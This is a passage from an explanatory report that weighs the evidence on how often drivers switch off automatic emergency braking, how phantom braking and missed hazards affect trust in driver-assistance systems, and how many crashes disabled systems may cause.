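The figures differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. A driver who once turned AEB off in a car wash could count towards the 34 percent. The Australian figure is 16 percent of the one in five drivers who had switched off any safety feature, and many of the other drivers surveyed may not have had AEB. Brake's *Vehicle safety technology* describes a British survey from March 2025 in which only 31 percent of drivers said their car had it. If the share is similar in Australia, about 10 percent of Australian drivers with AEB have switched it off.

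Some drivers are also mistaken about their own cars. In the survey by Brake, a road safety charity, 8 percent of drivers said they had switched off the emergency stop signal, which flashes the brake lights during hard braking, and 2 percent said the same of the event data recorder, although neither can be switched off.

The observed figure is more trustworthy but covers an unusual group of cars. Cox and colleagues recorded AEB settings only in cars that remember them after the engine is switched off, which made up 293 of the 2,384 vehicles in their sample. Most newer cars from the six manufacturers either turn AEB back on at every start or do not let drivers disable it. A driver who disables AEB before each trip in a car that resets it would not appear in the data. AEB was off in 14 percent of Ford F-150 pickups, but Ford allows this because owners may attach equipment such as a snowplough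 to the front bumper, so some may have had a good reason.

Drivers' reasons for turning AEB off are too vague to identify false alarms as the cause. In Brake's survey, 36 percent of drivers who had turned it off found it annoying, and 33 percent did not think it would make them safer. Correct warnings may have annoyed some of these drivers.

In 2016, IIHS researchers found lane-departure systems switched on in 51 percent of cars, compared with 93 percent for front collision systems. Drivers had reported more annoyance with lane alerts, which sound much more often in normal driving. By 2023, the figure for lane systems had risen to 87 percent, after many manufacturers had replaced beeps with vibration, added corrective steering or moved the off switch into a menu. Cox and colleagues found that systems with a menu setting were 15 percent more likely to be on than those with a button. How often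 drivers switch a system off therefore depends on how easy it is to do so, as well as on how well the system works.

### Supervising a car that makes mistakes

Drivers who supervise automation for long periods can describe what needless braking is like, but not how common it is. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports on 103 in-depth interviews with users of the two Tesla systems. Unexpected braking was among the problems they described. Because the study interviewed users, it probably under-represented people who had given up on the systems after such braking.

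Drivers can trust a car's braking even when it makes mistakes. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), also based on what Tesla users said, counted ten instances in which participants expressed trust in the car's braking. The car had responded to the driver's own reasons for braking, such as a traffic light, in eight of these instances but not in the other two. One participant had intervened at moments that felt unsafe but still grew more comfortable with the system over time. These are counts of remarks, so they cannot be used to estimate the proportion of Tesla drivers who trust the brakes.

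Experiments can compare the effects of the two errors more directly. In *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2023) and *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022), drivers in a simulator met eight situations in which the car might ask them to take over, such as deer or roadworks ahead. One group received eight genuine requests, another received four genuine requests and four false alarms, and for a third group the car missed four of the hazards. Both studies used this design because earlier work had found that false alarms and misses each reduce trust.

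The errors always came in the second, third, fifth and sixth situations, so everyone received genuine requests to take over in the last two. Comparing how quickly the groups took over in those two would measure an effect on behaviour, whereas a trust rating measures only what drivers say. *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019) collected such ratings during the drive by letting participants press buttons to raise or lower their trust rating on a five-point scale. That avoids relying on memory, but a driver can lower the rating without paying more attention to the road.

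The evidence is better on what happens to drivers' attention when automation has worked well. In another part of the Ingolstadt experiment, the car drove 8.7 km without an error and then ran wide on a bend into the path of an oncoming vehicle. By then, 29 of the 31 drivers using the automation had taken their hands off the wheel. All of them were watching the road, but none corrected the steering before the car crossed the centre line, and it spent an average of 1.9 seconds in the wrong lane. The fault was in the steering, not in a risk estimate, but a false safe prediction puts the supervising driver in much the same position because the car carries on and no alarm sounds until late.

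Paula and colleagues also cite an experiment by Young and colleagues in which automation failed to respond to a braking vehicle ahead. Drivers braked 1.0 to 1.5 seconds later than when driving manually, which adds 20 to 30 m to the stopping distance at 20 m/s. Another study they cite found that drivers who knew the system's limits could react as quickly as in manual driving. People who are trying to supervise can therefore also react late, and Uber's operator in Tempe, who was looking at her phone, is an extreme case.

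### The driver or rider behind

According to a German review of 160 sources, which Paula and colleagues summarise, drivers take about 0.7 seconds to brake when they expect to have to, and 1.0 to 1.5 seconds when surprised. For events that are both surprising and urgent, Paula and colleagues give a range of 0.8 to 1.3 seconds.

That half-second can cause a collision at short headways. In the earlier example of two cars braking hard from 20 m/s, 20 m apart, a follower who reacts in 0.8 seconds stops with 4 m to spare, while one who takes 1.3 seconds hits the car ahead at about 35 km/h. The 1.5 seconds used in most of the earlier calculations is at the slow end of these measurements, and the 2.5 seconds that Lucas-Estañ and colleagues assume is well beyond them. However, the measurements describe attentive drivers, and many people who run into the car ahead were presumably not paying attention.

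In *Phantom Braking in Automated Vehicles*, Berge, de Winter and colleagues (2024) measured reactions to needless braking itself, but their only participant was a member of the research team. She rode a stationary bicycle in virtual reality at nearly 30 km/h behind a simulated automated car. The car passed 64 pedestrian crossings, half of them with someone waiting, and made different errors in different runs.

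Whenever the car braked, with or without a pedestrian present, the cyclist braked 1.0 to 1.6 seconds later. The car stopped at 28 of the crossings, so she had good reason to expect braking, and a surprised cyclist might take longer to brake. The simulator also set her distance from the car, so the experiment did not measure how closely cyclists choose to follow.

On 12 occasions the car failed to stop for a waiting pedestrian, and the cyclist rode on too. Berge and colleagues suggest that she was relying on the car's judgement instead of looking at the crossing. But the virtual pedestrians never moved, so she had little reason to stop. If other people following a car do rely on its judgement, a false safe prediction could also mislead them.

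These experiments included no motorcyclists or lorry drivers, although motorcyclists were among those hurt in the Cruise and Zoox crashes and a loaded lorry takes longer to stop than a car. The recorded traffic described earlier, in which just over half of drivers strictly kept a safe distance, is more informative about headways than the simulators.

### From a false alarm to a missing brake

False danger signals can also cause harm indirectly. A driver who gets several may decide that the system is unreliable, switch it off, and later hit something that AEB would have detected.

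In The Connexion's *Drivers in France bring legal case over ‘phantom braking’*, a woman whose Dacia repeatedly braked with nothing in the way says she now disables its emergency brake every time she drives. She is one of eleven motorists who have filed a complaint over such braking, which the manufacturers dispute.

Simulator experiments test whether false alarms reduce trust or compliance, while surveys and dealership visits count disabled systems. None of the studies here follows the same drivers from a false alarm to a changed setting or to a crash. Research on other driver aids can have a similar gap. Doyle (2026), in *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don't trust them*, reports that Thatcham Research found wrong speed limits displayed at about one in ten to one in four of the places where the limit changed. Thatcham did not measure how many drivers switched the system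 off because of these errors.

The evidence for the last step comes mainly from calculation. According to Aftermarket Matters' *The number of crashes that could be avoided*, an analysis for Erie Insurance estimated that US drivers could have avoided more than 16,000 front-to-rear crashes in one year by leaving AEB on. The estimate assumes that AEB prevents 60 percent of such crashes. With the 49 percent that PARTS found, the total would be about 13,000. Neither figure subtracts the collisions that needless braking would have caused with AEB on.

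In the earlier example of a million cars, AEB prevents 5,000 collisions a year if every driver leaves it on. If 7 percent of drivers keep it off, 350 of those collisions happen, and if 34 percent do, 1,700 happen. Only some of these drivers switched it off because of false alarms. If we use the 36 percent who called AEB annoying as a rough stand-in for that share, false alarms indirectly cause about 130 collisions a year in the first case and 610 in the second. The true numbers could be lower, because drivers who find AEB annoying may be objecting to correct warnings.

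Crash recorders could test the last step directly. If cars without active AEB strike others twice as often as cars with it, and 7 percent of cars have it off, those cars should make up about 13 percent of the cars that strike others. Cox and colleagues cite an analysis of Hondas that had crashed, in which front collision systems were on about as often as in ordinary cars. This shows no sign of a large effect, but a proper test would look only at crashes in which the Honda hit the vehicle ahead.

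### Alarms that drivers accept

Some evidence suggests that drivers tolerate false alarms better than this route to harm implies. Front collision systems were on in 93 percent of equipped cars in 2016, and AEB was on in 93 percent in 2023. Over the same years, thousands of owners complained to NHTSA about needless braking. Most owners left AEB on even in cars that let them choose a lasting setting.

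Drivers may be more tolerant of an alarm when they can see what caused it. A road safety professional quoted in Brake's report says that drivers accept warnings "when they are plausible" and systems that rarely intervene. Tesla users who trusted their car's braking gave examples with obvious causes, such as red lights and vehicles ahead that braked hard. A slowdown for a pedestrian who steps to the kerb and stays there would probably bother drivers less than one for a shadow, even if engineers counted both as false alarms.

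This is plausible but largely untested in the work described here, because the professional was giving an opinion and the Tesla users were describing correct braking. A direct test would give two groups of drivers the same number of false alarms, with a visible cause for only one group, and record how each group responds to a real hazard and whether its drivers leave the system on.

Some drivers may adapt even to alarms that make no sense. Michael Passingham, a car expert at Which?, drove 11 cars in three months, and some braked for crossroads that did not exist. He could see why people switch such systems off, but he learned where to expect mistakes and thought they made him drive more attentively.
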